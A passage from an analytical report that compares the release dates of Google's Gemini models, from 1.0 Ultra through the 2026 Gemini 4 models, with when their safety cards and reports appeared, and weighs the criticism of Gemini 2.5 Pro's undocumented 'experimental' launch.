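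| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 12 November 2026 | No card listed on 23 November | At least 11 days |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November 2026 | No card listed on 23 November | At least 5 days |

For the last three models, the gap assumes that Google had not published a card somewhere else.

Google DeepMind's card index lists the Gemini 2.5 Pro card under 27 June 2025, the date of a later update, which would suggest a gap of 94 days between release and publication instead of 22. The index dates the Gemini 2.0 Flash card to 15 April 2025, four months after the experimental release, but an earlier version may have existed, so the real delay is unknown. An index date that matches the release day is more useful because the card must have existed by then.

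### Gemini 1.0 Ultra

Google released Gemini 1.0 Pro and Nano in December 2023 and held back Ultra, the largest model, until February 2024. It said at the time that it was still completing trust and safety checks on Ultra, including red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. According to the revised *Gemini* paper, outside testers had access to a December 2023 version of Ultra for several weeks, so their work probably continued after the smaller models launched.

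This is the best evidence that Google has held back a Gemini model for safety work. However, Google did not attribute the delay to the council, and it may also have had commercial reasons to launch the cheaper models first. In the introduction to the revision, Google placed impact assessments, evaluations and mitigations before deployment decisions but gave no dates.

Google had also promised to expand the report before Ultra became generally available. The revision describes the chatbot as "formerly known as Bard", a name Google dropped in February 2024, when paying users got access to Ultra through Gemini Advanced. The revision therefore probably wasn't published before those users had the model. Google may still have kept its promise if "generally available" meant available to developers.

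### The "experimental" label on Gemini 2.5 Pro

A similar question about what counts as a release caused a public dispute in 2025. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public for free on 25 March as an experimental release. It published nothing about its safety testing that day, according to the timeline in *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in the development of the most powerful AI. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini told the news site TechCrunch that there was no model card because the company considered the release experimental. Google published the card on 16 April, when it made the model available as a "preview".

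An experimental label warns customers that a model may change or break, and it lets the developers learn from real use before they promise a stable service. It is a weaker reason to delay a safety document, because the harm a model can do depends on its abilities and on who can use it.

Google also seems to have changed the model little, if at all, before documenting it. In a footnote to the 9 May update of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google explained that the model it had earlier called the Preview was the Experimental version from 25 March. The April card therefore described a model that the public had already been using for three weeks.

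### Whether the tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro came first

On 2 April, a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company had run development and assurance evaluations before releasing the model, as Nolan and Kahn reported in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (2025). Only the experimental version was available then, so the statement must refer to the launch on 25 March.

In the May card, Google added that the council had reviewed the assurance results and "made release decisions". Google also used the weaker phrase "informs release decisions" for Gemini 2.5 that year. If the council's decisions covered the experimental launch, it must have reviewed the results before the public got access.

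It is less clear whether the tests for severe risks came before release. Google wrote in the same card that its evaluations of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a Critical Capability Level. At the time, Google ran these tests at regular intervals and after exceptional jumps in capability. If a model stayed under the alert thresholds, Google assumed that models built before the next round of tests would not reach the critical levels, so it could release a new model between rounds.

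Google did not date the tests in which 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. If it ran them after 25 March, the public was using the model before Google knew the model had reached that threshold. There is no direct evidence of this. The spokesperson's statement may have covered these tests, since Google had counted tests of dangerous capabilities among its assurance evaluations for Gemini 1.0. Google could have settled the question by dating each result, which would not have helped an attacker.

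Testing also continued after the first launch. Google updated 2.5 Pro on 6 May and revised the model card three days later. It checked the new version for child safety and repeated some of the cyberattack tests, but relied on the March version's results for the other severe risks. The new version solved 22 of the 48 main hacking challenges, and the old one solved 21. The new version was better on two of the three coding benchmarks and slightly worse on most other tests, so limited retesting seems reasonable. Still, a statement that review came before release could mean a full set of tests for one version and only a few for the next.

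### Objections to the delay

Google had made voluntary commitments on safety reporting. In July 2023, it committed at the White House to publish reports on major new models, including the results of safety evaluations. In May 2024, it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul.

Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the six-page card "meager". Kahn and Nolan reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025) that Bankston suggested Google had released the model before finishing its safety tests and still hadn't finished them in mid-April. He thought it was also possible that Google had finished the tests but had a new policy of withholding the results until it released the model to all its users.

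Google's reply fits the second explanation better. A spokesperson called the suggestion that the company had broken its commitments "inaccurate" and said a fuller technical report would follow the final release of the model family. Google published a longer report in late June, about three months after the public first got access. But both explanations could be true, because a policy of publishing later would also hide any unfinished tests.

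In August 2025, 60 UK lawmakers signed an open letter, centred on the Seoul commitments, that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust". Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that they also objected to Google's refusal to confirm whether government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute had taken part in testing. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that the institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. By then, the model had been public for five months. The statement Nolan quoted gives no date for the institute's tests, so it doesn't establish that they took place before the launch.

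PauseAI, which published the letter, based its case on two of the Seoul commitments. The first is to assess a model's risks before deploying it. A company could do that without publishing anything, so a late model card is not in itself a breach. PauseAI claimed only that Google had violated the "spirit" of this commitment. The second is to explain how outside bodies, including governments, take part in the assessment. PauseAI has a stronger case here, because Google did not answer Fortune's direct questions in April about government testing. On 28 April, Google added a mention of outside testers to the card but did not name them.

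The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible, which would end the argument over experimental releases. They also wanted safety reports on a set schedule and exact timelines for outside testing. The timelines would be especially useful because the testers could confirm them.

### Gemini 3 Pro

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025 and published its model card the same day. The longer Frontier Safety Framework report is dated only November 2025, so Google published it at most 12 days later. In the card, Google DeepMind wrote that it had conducted ethics and safety reviews "ahead of the model's release". It did not date the reviews, but it must have had the card's test results by release day. Outsiders could not tell whether it had test results for Gemini 2.5 Pro by that model's release day.

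According to the framework report, Google DeepMind now tested for severe risks for the first external deployment of each new frontier model. It reassessed later versions only if they had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. This tied the tests to a launch, but their timing could still depend on whether Google counted an experimental release as an external deployment.

Some of the testing was on a version of Gemini 3 Pro that the public never used. Outside groups examined a similar earlier version, and Google also ran its full set of tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks on an earlier version. After finding no material change in capability, Google did limited extra testing for those risks on the final model. The compromise is understandable, because a test lasting several weeks is hard to fit in if developers keep adjusting the model until shortly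 before launch. However, a late change could still have made the model more dangerous in a way the comparison missed.

Prompt publication provides only limited evidence about the decision itself. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an essay whose examples include both Gemini 3 Pro documents, argues that a candid and detailed safety document can still leave readers with "only partial traceability to the decision record".

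### Four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks

On 30 September 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the first Gemini 4 model was "rolling out soon". Trusted testers were due to get Argon first, according to *Gemini 4 Argon Access* (2026), CodeReport Global's guide for developers. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers.

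Google published Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) two hours after that second announcement, and the model card has the same date. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), also from October, is more than 90 pages long and has sections on independent external testing for cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Argon therefore launched with far more safety documentation than Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

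Google staged the release of Carbon in a similar way. Kavukcuoglu announced it as the company's strongest model on 28 October in *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026). Google gave it first to a select group of cybersecurity defenders, then opened it on 10 November to businesses, paying developers and subscribers on its most expensive plan, as Keverenge reported in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (2026). A head start can help defenders fix weaknesses before attackers get the same tool. The delay may also have given Google time to finish its own checks, but that is a guess.

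According to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon*, a software directory entry, Google also said it was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for testing models before release. If the government tested Carbon, it could confirm the dates of at least some of the tests.

Google began offering each of the other two models on the day it announced that model. It announced Hydrogen on 12 November, in Kavukcuoglu's *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (2026), and Neon on 18 November, in Kavukcuoglu's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). The exception was a security version of Neon, which was to go to trusted defenders first, according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Neon*.

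On 23 November, the most recent entry in Google DeepMind's index was from 5 November, before Carbon, Hydrogen or Neon was widely available. The company may have been slow to update the page and may have added cards for all three later.

Google's rule for later versions allows it to rely on earlier tests when capabilities have not changed much, so it might argue that its work on Argon covered the newer models. That argument would be hard to defend for Carbon, which Google advertised as having state-of-the-art cybersecurity abilities. Hydrogen may have needed a new assessment too. The headline of Riley's *Google releases Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a lower-cost model said to outscore Argon* (2026) suggests that it was more than a cheaper version of Argon.

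Google announced all four models within 49 days, but it could have spent more than 12 days reviewing each one, because teams can test several models at once, start long before a launch, and reuse some results across related models. Senior reviewers' time is harder to increase. If the same people considered all four models and read something like the Argon report for each, they probably had less time per model than they did for Gemini 1.0, when outside testers alone had several weeks with Ultra. Google was also reportedly moving its responsibility team out of DeepMind in September, just before the first of these launches. It could have kept up by automating more tests or adding reviewers, and the pace alone is not evidence that it skipped a review.
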